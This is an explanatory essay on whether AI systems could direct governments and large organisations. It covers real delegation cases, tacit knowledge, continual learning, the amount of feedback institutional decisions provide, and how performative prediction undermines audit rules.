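# Can AI run governments and complex organisations? Current limits and the prospects of scaling

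## What running an institution involves and how far AI has been entrusted with it

Companies, public agencies and ministries are institutions, lasting organisations in which many people work towards common purposes with shared money and staff and, in the case of government, legal powers over others. People have always directed them. Computer programs have long settled routine matters inside them, such as the size of a benefit payment, and since the arrival of language models (the technology behind chatbots), software also drafts their letters, writes their code and answers their customers. Whether AI could also direct institutions, and whether larger models with more data would succeed where present ones fail, depends partly on the technology and partly on what directing an institution involves.

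### The work beyond the task

An ordinary city housing department, invented here as an example, lets municipal flats, inspects private rentals, pays rent support to poor households and finds beds for people who have lost their homes. Much of its work consists of tasks with a definite end, such as checking that an application is complete, working out a household's rent support or writing to a landlord about a broken boiler. A supervisor can tell whether the letter or the sum is right by looking at it.

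The director's work is different. In January she has to decide whether to put the year's effort into damp flats or the waiting list. She can't settle this from the files, because it depends on whose hardship the city wants to relieve first. Then she has to divide forty inspectors among nine districts, and a repair budget among buildings that all need it. Her advisers disagree about an old tower block. The finance office wants to sell it, the engineers want to repair it, and the lawyers point to the tenants' contracts. Each is right about something, but she still has to choose one course.

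The effects of a decision often appear late and are hard to separate from other causes. If a housing official changes the rule for allocating flats, the effect on homelessness may take a year to appear. By then rents may have gone up and a factory may have closed, and both also affect the figures. The official is also accountable for her decisions. If an eviction turns out to have been unlawful, she has to explain it to the council and perhaps to a court, and she may lose her post.

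*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) makes much the same distinction. Language models now do well at short tasks with a clear goal, few actions and quick feedback, but running an organisation takes a long series of decisions, made while conditions keep changing and most of what matters can be seen only through indirect signs.

A good deal of this work happens in conversation. Asianet Newsable's *McKinsey Report Explores How Executive AI Can Enhance CEO Decisions* summarises a paper by the consultancy McKinsey, which cites a twelve-year Harvard Business School study in which the average chief executive worked 62.5 hours a week and spent less than half of that time advancing strategic priorities. The chief executive of one company in McKinsey's paper attended 1,800 meetings in a year, and nearly 500 of them ended without a decision. McKinsey treats such figures as a case for AI assistance,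 but one company proves little. The meetings that ended without a decision were not obviously wasted either, because people probably used some of them to find out what their colleagues would accept, which is part of reconciling advice.

### Models, agents and the software around them

Developers train language models on large amounts of text. The models can then produce text, and current versions can also write code and use software tools. An agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with limited human prompting. Kannan explains in *What happens when AI moves from assisting to acting autonomously* that a model that only generates text gives a government official a summary or an answer, whereas an agent can look things up in databases, make a plan and carry out parts of the administrative procedure itself.

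The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Depending on the harness, the housing department's model could be a chatbot on a website or could open case files and prepare payments. An automated decision system, a broader and older category, is any software, from fixed rules to statistical models, that decides individual cases or strongly influences the decision. A program that calculates rent support from income and household size is an automated decision system, even though it contains no language model.

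Scaling means improving models with more computation, data and training, including training by trial and error on tasks. Better tools and procedures count separately. If the housing department's agent makes fewer mistakes because it has a better search function, that is progress, but it isn't evidence of what a larger model would do.

What a model can do in a particular case also depends on its context, meaning the information about the situation available to it when it acts. Some of the relevant information is in tables, and much of the rest is unstructured data such as emails, meetings, case notes and conversations. Some is not recorded anywhere. For example, an experienced inspector may know that when a certain landlord reports damp as "repaired", he has painted over it. This is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work and judgements but have not written down, and often could not.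 The inspector learned it on the job. The machine equivalent would be continual learning, which means improving lastingly from experience rather than looking up stored notes.

### Why a long task is not an organisation

Researchers often measure the progress of agents by their time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person a working day. Measured horizons have lengthened from one generation of models to the next, but this trend alone does not establish that they will reach a month, a year or a director's term of office.

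I

t is doubtful what such a line would then measure. Nobody can compute a success rate without an agreed end to the task and a way to score it, so every task in the measurement, however long, arrives with its goal already fixed. The director's year has no such end, and choosing the goal is the larger part of her job. Her decisions also get in each other's way. Inspectors whom she sends north to deal with damp are missing in the south, where licences then pile up, and a new housing law in June can change what would count as success for all of it. A model could do each piece well and still run the department badly. In the simulated software company that Chen and colleagues built, none of the models they tested matched a rule-based baseline, which is a simple fixed strategy without a language model.

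### Three levels of delegation

How much an institution delegates to an AI system is separate from how capable the system is. At the lowest level of delegation, the AI makes a recommendation and an official decides. At the middle level, the AI prepares an action, such as an eviction notice or a payment, but an official must sign off before it goes out. At the highest level, the AI decides alone, and people review the outcome only afterwards, if at all.

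The housing department could use one model at every level on the same day. It might advise the director on the tower block, draft rent-support decisions for a caseworker to sign, and renew landlords' licences by itself. In practice, the boundary between human approval and sole decision by the system is unclear. A caseworker who signs three hundred drafts a day has no time to read them, so the system is making the decisions even if the rules say the caseworker is.

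Official statements often leave unclear how far AI is entrusted with decisions. Australia's industry department says it uses AI to support staff and does not use it for decisions that affect people or organisations "without human oversight", according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. Oversight could mean that a person signs off each case or reviews the totals once a month.

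### What institutions have handed over so far

By September 2026 the best models were near the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Yet news coverage up to early December 2026 includes no case of a government or large company giving an AI general authority to make decisions, though unreported private arrangements may exist. The cases that come closest to an exception help explain this contrast.

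The nearest case is in Kazakhstan, where in October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the state holding company that controls much of the country's oil, uranium, railways and power grid, gave an AI system called SKAI a voting seat on its board. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that the president put the company's assets at $96 billion and that the prime minister chairs its board. By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six board meetings and voted "for" on practically every item, like the other members, according to *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (BAQ.KZ, 2026). Its vote seems to have changed little or nothing, so the record does not show whether SKAI has sound judgement or a habit of agreeing. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) notes that the financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful and that SKAI stays on the board as a pilot.

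The fund had presented SKAI as a way to make its governance more transparent. Smolina writes that in November 2026 investigators detained the fund's chief executive on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and that in December the president ordered another overhaul. SKAI held one vote among several, so these events don't show how well it performed, but they do show that people were still responsible for the fund.

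Elsewhere, boards mostly use AI only for advice. Directors and executives at Lloyds Banking Group reportedly use an agent to plan agendas and do analysis before meetings. Birchall also quotes the head of a firm that sells AI software to boards, who would welcome a system that interrupts a discussion to disagree but calls giving it a formal vote "a dangerous leap". A recruiter of directors told Birchall he knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but said this was still very uncommon.

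Small businesses have gone further. Skyfall AI, a start-up in San Francisco, bought three digital businesses and runs them on its system Steve. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of them increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. With only three firms and no comparison group, we cannot tell how much of either result is due to the software. Skyfall AI calls Steve an "AI CEO" in its own announcement, but also says there that a human owner still sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions, which are what distinguish a director's job from her staff's.

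The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents run half of its federal services and operations within two years, an unusually large target for a government. Its minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, explained the figure in Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Officials reviewed all government services and judged that about 70%, including document renewals, could tolerate some use of AI, while in the other 30% the risk of a mistake was too high to consider it. The minister draws "a red line" at decisions that would affect someone's livelihood. By that standard, the housing department could let an agent renew a landlord's paperwork but probably not decide who gets a flat. Every federal agent must also connect to a central system that logs its actions for audit.

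The services already running fit this description. Abu Dhabi's government platform renews certain licences without waiting for the customer to ask, so it makes decisions without a human in a narrow field (WAM, *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services*, 2026). WAM, the state news agency, also reports that Dubai's electricity and water authority has made 16 of its 21 services "autonomous". Thirteen of those 16 rest on a framework for reconciling payments, so much of the work described as autonomous is bookkeeping.

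Many other governments are still experimenting with AI. OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* cites a European Commission collection of nearly 1,500 uses of AI in the EU's public sector, of which 58% were still in planning, development or pilot. The share in operation was rising. In a Latin American database that share is 70%, though the database is based on public information, which tends to leave out pilots. Governments in the OECD's review mostly used older techniques, so the novelty of language models does not explain the delay. The recurring obstacles are a lack of skills, data that agencies cannot share with one another, too little guidance and an aversion to risk.

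Companies report more freedom for their agents. IT-Online's *CAIOs see where AI creates value, but don't decide investments* (2026) describes an IBM survey of more than 1,600 heads of AI. In the survey, 48% said that agents initiate and execute actions across their workflows, and 61% said that their organisation had clearly defined who or what may make decisions and applied the rules consistently. These figures are probably somewhat high, because IBM sells such systems and the respondents' jobs depend on them. An "action" may also be something as minor as sending a reminder email.

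### Capability, reliability and authority

Much of the disagreement over whether AI can run institutions comes from treating three gaps as one.

The capability gap concerns whether a system can do the work at all. For example, it might have to read a homelessness application with contradictory letters and missing documents and reach a decision that a good caseworker would defend, or draw up a repair budget that would last through a bad winter. Exam-style tests and simulated companies both provide evidence of capability. The simulations are closer to a director's work, but only within a world that their designers have written. A single success shows that a system can do a task, but it is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

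Reliability is measured over every attempt. A housing department that handles 10,000 applications a year and gets 99% of them right still wrongs a hundred households, and they may be the ones with unusual paperwork. Errors also accumulate over the steps of a job. If a job takes a hundred steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole job comes out right about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so this figure is too pessimistic, but an early misunderstanding can also spoil every later step. Repeated runs of a simulation provide some evidence about reliability, and shops that agents run for real customers provide more. The best record of reliability across a whole population comes from automated decisions in welfare and taxation, but many of those systems contain no language model, so their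 failures are weak evidence about what the newest models can do.

Authority concerns whether a system is permitted to decide and who is accountable if it decides wrongly. The relevant evidence is in laws, court rulings and what institutions allow in practice, and test scores have no direct bearing on it. In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court ruled in a case about the chatbot to which the government had given the title of minister. It held that the use of AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Al Olama similarly says in Gulf News that the institution that deployed an agent is responsible for harm it causes to citizens.

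Better models could narrow the authority gap in some places but not in others. The Emirati limits follow from the risk of error, so a more reliable agent might well be given wider authority. The Kazakh regulator's objection to SKAI rests on the country's company law, under which only a natural person may sit on a board and an independent director must bear personal and fiduciary responsibility (the duty to act in the company's interest), according to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. Even if SKAI were right on every item, the objection would stand until the legislature changed the law.

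## Whether more data and richer context can supply what institutions know

Gaps in capability and reliability, unlike the legal objection to SKAI, might close as models improve. People usually expect this because models could be given information they now lack. A housing director knows thousands of things about her city that no language model has been given. If her department wrote them down and gave them to a model, the model might do her job as well as she does, or better, because it could read every file, which she can't do.

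### The argument from data

Spelled out, this argument has four premises:

1. Many failures of present models come from missing context.
2. Institutions can record that context, including unstructured data.
3. Models can use the record, through training, long context, retrieval (searching stored documents and reading what turns up) or continual learning.
4. Outcomes give enough feedback for a model to learn good management.

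With the first three alone, a model could combine what the staff already know. It also needs feedback to identify which of the staff's habits work and to adjust when the city changes.

Several well-known texts each supply part of the argument, but none contains all of it. The oldest is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit growing computation outperform methods that rely on human insight by a large margin. He added that because minds are so complex, researchers should stop trying to write their contents into programs and build in only methods that can discover such complexity. If Sutton is right, a large enough model will find the rules of good administration without anyone having to write them down. But his examples were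 chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where a program can quickly learn whether it was right. The lesson applies to a ministry only if the premise about feedback holds.

Six years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that data from humans had taken AI a long way, but that agents would become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He has since left Google DeepMind to start a company based on this idea, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round (*Era of Experience*, 2026). An office archive differs from this kind of experience because it records what people did, and a model trained on it will tend to do the same, including their mistakes.

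*What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, describes where this might lead. Patel imagines Google under an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai gets filtered reports and dashboards, whereas the AI version has copies working on every product and with every customer, and a central model absorbs what they have all seen, including tacit knowledge. Patel is only 25% sure that this is roughly right. He also assumes from the start that AIs can do basically anything a human can, so the essay describes what his premises would imply but provides no evidence that they are true.

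### How much missing context explains

Patel's later piece, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), offers some support for the idea that missing context causes failures. Patel says he spent probably more than a hundred hours on small language-model tools for his podcast, and he rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The same model had improved within a few minutes, so the improvement must have come from the context.

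That is one writer's experience with 2025 models, and it concerns taste in prose, which a single rewritten paragraph can convey rather well. Other failures may have a different cause. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, a model given the whole file could still generalize wrongly from it.

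One could separate the two explanations by giving the same file on the old tower block to a model and to an experienced housing director from another city, who doesn't know the building either. If the director does much better, missing local context can't be the main reason for the model's failure. Comparisons between a human with years in the job and a model with a two-page briefing can't settle this, though people often cite them as if they could.

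### What an institution can write down

Doubts about whether such knowledge can be recorded predate office computers. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never have the information. Much of what matters in a decision is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among many people and soon out of date. He thought that such knowledge, by its nature, could not enter into the statistics a central authority would receive. In the housing department, a caretaker knows on Tuesday that a flat will fall empty on Friday because the tenant has just told him, while the head office has only a quarterly vacancy rate. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should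 decide, with market prices coordinating their plans.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this dispute into a mathematical model and asked how AI would change the answer. The model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a café chain. The managers put effort into learning their neighbourhoods, and they put in more when they would keep some of the benefit after a break with headquarters. Two numbers then matter. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the return to effort rises when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that return which a manager could get alone. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to create more value if

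λ > 1 + 3α.

If managers could get a fifth of the return alone (α = 0.2), coordination has to raise it by more than 60%.

Hayek's conclusion follows if the café managers can't pass on what they know. Headquarters may own the ovens, but they are worth nothing to it without the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The gains from coordination disappear, and it is better for the managers to own the cafés. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can have both the ovens and the knowledge, and the inequality applies again.

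Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider how much a headquarters can take in. If there are N similar cafés and it can process only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With nine cafés and the same α of 0.2, a headquarters that can process all nine needs a multiplier above 1.25, while one that can process only three needs a multiplier above 3.75. Models that read more at once raise K, which favours the centre.

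The algebra shows what would happen if AI could extract local knowledge. For evidence that it does, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn to history, mostly in retail. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields had a central system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked every store to its headquarters by satellite from 1987, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock. Local discretion did shrink. But tills count sales automatically and shops learn within hours whether a cookie sells, so these cases are weak evidence about knowledge that is harder to count.

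Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, raised a different difficulty in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face without being able to say how, and an experienced inspector may feel that something is wrong in a flat before she knows what. Hayek's caretaker could phone the head office if anyone there had time to listen, but the inspector can't yet put what she has noticed into words.

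Language models weaken both objections. Hayek's planners needed tables of numbers, but a model can read the caretaker's message as he typed it. Polanyi's objection is weaker because models learn from examples and don't need stated rules. Programs now recognise faces although nobody could tell them how, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that pick up experts' rules of thumb from transcripts and eye-tracking. But models can learn such knowledge only if it leaves traces. If the inspector's reports show that damp keeps coming back in flats where a landlord claimed to have repaired it, a model can connect the damp with the landlord's claims even if she never explains her suspicion. It can't learn of her suspicion if she only visits those flats first and writes nothing down.

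Child welfare is a good test of how much gets into the record, because caseworkers have to write so much. *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2022) describes case notes as a rich account of decisions, relationships, conflicts and obstacles that researchers had previously found hard to quantify. A planner in the 1940s lacked this kind of material. But *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022), a study of one agency in the American Midwest, cautions that the notes rest on workers' impressions and that some workers leave out details, such as living conditions, that they have already entered in an assessment form. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) reports that caseworkers also deliberately omit facts for legal reasons during criminal investigations. It cites police reports on a single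 home, which one officer found in fair condition with food and another found dirty with none. Giving a model more documents of this kind wouldn't show which officer was right.

Some of these gaps will shrink. Departments can transcribe meetings that used to go unrecorded, and Japan's library of officials' know-how is meant to preserve what experienced staff would otherwise take with them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the human advantage to narrow to rare cases with little data and to signals that someone has to be in the room to notice, such as a tone of voice. In a housing or child-protection office, rare cases make up a large share of what reaches the director, even if they are a small share of the total. Recording can also change behaviour, since staff who know that a system will judge them by their notes may write them to suit the system.

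AI could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar built a model in which a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular situation. People who work out their own situation also add a little to general knowledge. AI agents that give ready-made recommendations make this effort less worthwhile, so general knowledge could gradually disappear, according to MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026). The result is theoretical and has no data behind it. Still, if a department's junior inspectors only confirm the software's findings, in ten years there will be few senior inspectors for the software to learn from, which is a problem unless it can learn from the flats directly.

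Better recording also does not necessarily move decisions to the top. Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, sits at headquarters, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could give a franchised café's owner what headquarters knows, and she might then leave the chain. So even capturing institutional knowledge completely could lead either to many small organisations using AI or to one AI running a large organisation.

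### Looking things up and learning

If the department does have a good record, a model can use it in two ways. Much of the disagreement about the next few years is over whether the easier way is enough.

The easier option is to look things up. In the case of the landlord who paints over damp, someone (or the agent itself) writes a note about the trick after an inspection, and the harness stores it. In March a complaint arrives from another of his buildings, and the harness searches for similar notes. The search may fail, for instance because this building is in the name of his management company. If it succeeds, the model reads the note and asks for a second visit. The case doesn't change the model itself, so if a different landlord uses the same trick, the model will help only if the search finds the old note and the model recognises that it applies.

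An inspector who has caught four such landlords learns to notice fresh paint under a window and to distrust a repair invoice with no roofer on it, even if she forgets all four cases. The equivalent for a language model would be a change in its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set in training and normally leave fixed after release. Developers can train a finished model further on an institution's records, but somebody has to prepare the data and check the result. The new training can also damage older abilities, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning would mean updating the weights steadily and safely while the model is in use.

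Patel compares the present method to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each try once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns the instrument, however good the notes become. Patel found the same weakness in Claude Code, a programming agent that summarises a long session when its context fills up. The agent would often undo an improvement they had struggled to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. An AI agent running a café in Stockholm forgot orders, which suggests that even simple facts can get lost.

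The saxophone comparison fits office work less well, because much of the skill there does pass through text. Ministries survive the replacement of their entire staff partly through files and handbooks, though they also seat new officials next to old ones for months, which supports Patel's argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the problem is solved. That seems right for recurring tasks with stable requirements, and agencies have many of them.

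Long context helps more than sceptics sometimes allow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the capacity of models in 2025 at between 200,000 and a million tokens (word fragments), or up to a couple of thousand pages. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) studied a Canadian child welfare agency where an average family had 73 case notes of roughly 250 words each. That is about 18,000 words, which fits easily. The 720 families together had 52,748 notes, or some 13 million words, which don't fit. A model could therefore read all the notes on one family before a decision, but it would depend on search or training to find patterns across the agency.

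Moon and colleagues also tested how well a model understood the notes. They asked it, one note at a time, whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed progress on a goal in the family's service plan. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.60 in cases of up to 145 days, 0.40 in cases of 233 to 387 days and 0.47 in the longest cases. In long cases, new problems kept disrupting the plan. For example, a goal might be for a father to improve his contact with a child, and then a court would put him under house arrest.

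The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small and by now old model that could run on the agency's own machines, and gave it each note without the rest of the case, so the result doesn't establish a limit on language models in general. Several of the errors look fixable. A larger model might recognise the hospital acronym and the name of a mental-health form that this one missed. The model also confused one parent with another because the researchers had removed the names, which an agency working with its own files could leave in. But more context would not let a model match practitioners' judgment where they haven't agreed among themselves. In one case, a caseworker who was supposed to refer two separated parents to a mediator ended up, unwillingly, mediating between them herself, and practitioners at the agency could see grounds both for and against counting this as progress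 on the goal.

Patel expects lasting learning to come, but gradually. In his December 2025 essay, copied in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observes that companies are paying to train models in advance on web browsers and spreadsheets. He reasons that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. In passages that readers quote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he predicts that laboratories will probably release something in 2026 that they call continual learning, and that human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years. One of those readers objects that training in enough different environments might teach a model how to learn. The reader proposes settling the question by testing whether models with more such training pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once in use, without further training.

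### How much feedback a decision gives

A model that can learn from experience still needs experience that teaches something. How much it needs is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a department's decisions turn out well half the time, and a new way of deciding would raise this to 55%, a gain that any director would be glad of. To detect it, she makes some decisions the old way and some the new way and compares the results. She wants an 80% chance of noticing the improvement if it is real, and no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of decisions she needs in each group, or arm, is

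n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the two error rates. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many decisions. The two arms together need about 3,120 decisions.

A software team that tries 500 changes a day, and sees immediately whether each one passes its tests, has enough cases in a week. The housing department, with 10,000 applications a year, has enough in less than four months, though it may have to wait another year to learn how the households fared. A national policy that voters or auditors judge once every four years would take about 12,500 years to produce as many cases.

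The last figure is absurd, partly because the comparison is crude. Large effects show up much sooner. If the new method raised good outcomes from 50% to 70%, about 90 decisions in each arm would be enough to detect it, so an institution can discover a disaster quickly even when it can't discover a modest improvement. Recording only a yes-or-no verdict also discards information. A policy affects rents, waiting times and complaints long before its four years are up, and a model could learn from these, provided they predict whether the policy will achieve its purpose.

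When the director changes the rule for allocating flats, she makes one decision that affects 10,000 households. She can't count them as 10,000 separate trials, because a factory closure would affect them all together. She also never sees what would have happened under the old rule, which is why a trial needs two arms. She could draw lots among families with an equal claim to a flat, but she can't evict tenants at random to study the effects. And if a new housing law arrives after the first 2,000 decisions, those decisions reflect conditions that no longer apply.

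Training runs into the same delay. Patel notes that as tasks get longer, an agent has to work for hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so each lesson takes more computation. In his essay on automated firms, he concedes a related point from the writer Gwern Branwen, that planning inside an organisation can be very efficient but needs an outside measure of success to correct it. For a company that measure is profit and loss, but a ministry has no quarterly equivalent.

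Yet human directors don't make 3,120 comparable decisions either, and some of them are good at the job. Their skill must come from general knowledge of people, from stories about other cities, and from understanding why a policy failed rather than just recording that it did. Language models have read more such stories than any director. Needing that many decisions is therefore a problem for a model that learns management from scratch by trial and error, but much less of one for a model that starts with good judgement and corrects it occasionally. Its success then depends on how much it can learn from a few cases. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig remark that a toddler may recognise elephants after a couple of pictures while current systems typically need many, and Sutskever makes much the same complaint about generalisation.

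### Simulation and pooling

An AI could get more feedback by practising in a simulation. Patel imagines his AI chief executive trying out a takeover and simulating the next three years of the market, then using its last five minutes of computing time on a thousand alternatives. AlphaZero, another of Silver's programs, became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, which worked because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly. Nobody knows the equivalent rules for a city, so a simulated housing market contains its designers' guesses about how landlords respond to a rent cap. The designers would have to check these guesses against the same slow and ambiguous history that made a simulator attractive. An agent that practises there for a million simulated years learns what would work if the guesses were right. Simulation is more promising for parts of the job with well-understood mechanics,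 such as planning inspectors' routes or estimating how a queue will grow.

The other way is to pool results across organisations. If 1,000 towns each judged one housing policy every four years, they would need four rounds, or 16 years, to collect 3,120 results, which is slow but no longer unrealistic. Copies of a model have an advantage over human officials here because, in Patel's account, they could combine what each has learned, so that one AI in effect learns every job at once. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, likewise claims in *AI at Work* that they can retain knowledge and share it instantly across a firm, but adds that faster feedback loops don't guarantee smarter ones.

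Pooling has its own limits. Towns differ, and a rule that works where flats stand empty may fail where none do. Competing companies won't share their results, and agencies' inability to share data already holds back AI in government. Patel himself came to expect diminishing returns. In the December essay, as quoted on Dwarkesh Podcast, the first thousand AI consultants each learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand learn less. A reader disagrees about jobs such as research, where he thinks even the billionth copy will meet something important and new. Also, if all 1,000 towns followed the same model's advice, they would all adopt the same policy and there would be nothing left to compare, so someone would have to make some of them do something different.

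### What each side expects of newer models

If the data argument is right, a given model should keep getting better at management as its records become fuller. Newer models should also make better use of the same records in the same harness. The gains should be largest in long, messy cases like those Llama failed at in Toronto-style casework, because they have the most to read.

Sceptics like Patel expect newer models to keep improving at work with a quick and clear result, such as code, but to improve much less at running organisations. They would expect an agent running a shop to be no more skilled in its sixth month than in its first week, apart from what it can find in its notes. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, by 2028, and that one would be able to learn any office job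 as easily and quickly as a person by 2032.

Some results would not fit neatly into this division. If a newer model does much better with the same records, scaling has worked, but missing context can't have held the older model back. If an old model improves after somebody rewrites its instructions, the improvement comes from the harness. If a model does well in a simulated year with daily sales figures, that supports the premises about context and its use, but it doesn't show how well the model would handle a housing policy whose results come in after the next election.

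## Problems that more data would not remove

Even if the housing department recorded everything, down to the caretaker's messages and the inspector's suspicions, and had a model that could use all of it, claimants and landlords would still change their behaviour once they knew the department's rules. The public would still disagree about what the department should try to achieve, and somebody would still have to answer for its decisions. Human officials face these problems too, so none of the three shows by itself that an AI would do worse.

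### People respond to the rule

A city might judge its housing department by the length of its waiting list. Staff can shorten the list by housing people or, much more cheaply, by writing to everyone on it and removing those who don't reply within two weeks. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that heavy use of an indicator also distorts the work it was meant to monitor. If the housing staff rely on letters, the list no longer measures need, and they spend their time removing names instead of housing people.

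These laws are rules of thumb, but *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a mathematical form. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default and therefore charges him more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the model's settings, which in a simple case might be a single number, such as the amount above which an agency audits a claim. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that appears once the institution uses θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, or cost, of applying θ to a case z, the average cost in use is

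PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The optimal point θₒ is the setting with the lowest cost after people have reacted to it:

θₒ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The stable point θₛ is the best setting for the cases that it has itself brought about, so retraining on those cases returns the same setting:

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ).

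An invented example shows how an audit rule can fail when claimants respond to it. Each year an agency receives 1,000 honest claims, spread evenly between zero and €20,000, and 100 false ones. Each false claimant is entitled to €5,000 but asks for €12,000 if nobody checks. An audit costs €100 and recovers any overpayment. When the agency starts auditing every claim above €10,000, the false claimants lower their claims to €9,900. The agency now audits 500 honest people and overpays the false claimants by €490,000 a year.

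Suppose the agency later finds out which claims were false and retrains the model. On the new data, the cheapest rule is to audit claims above €9,800, which would catch all 100 false claims. But the next year the false claims are for €9,700, so the threshold drops to €9,600, and so on. After 21 retrainings, the threshold is €5,800 and the false claims are for €5,700. Catching them would now cost €82,000 in audits and save only €70,000, so after the next retraining the cheapest rule is to audit nothing. The false claims then return to €12,000 and the cycle repeats.

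| Audit every claim above | False claimants ask for | Cost of audits | Overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | €9,900 | €50,000 | €490,000 | €540,000 |
| €5,800 | €5,700 | €71,000 | €70,000 | €141,000 |
| €5,100 | €5,000 (what they are owed) | €74,500 | €0 | €74,500 |
| No audits | €12,000 | €0 | €700,000 | €700,000 |

This agency has no stable point. Its optimal point is a line fixed at €5,100, where cheating gains nothing. That rule looks like a waste of money because 745 audits a year find no fraud. A model trained on those results would recommend abolishing the rule.

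Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the cases shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how abruptly its slope can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. The audit rule doesn't meet these conditions because its loss jumps at the line. A claim just above the line costs one audit, while a false claim just below it can cost thousands.

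Even a stable model may be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal points lie close together when people react weakly and the loss function curves strongly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warn that a stable solution can be far from optimal without such conditions, and they propose searching for the optimum directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) compares this approach to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and allows for the other's response. The agency would have to know how claimants respond to rules it has never tried, and old claims don't contain that information. It could learn some of this by varying the rule, but the theory assumes that the same model always produces the same reaction, while real claimants also learn from one another and may react differently to the same model over time.

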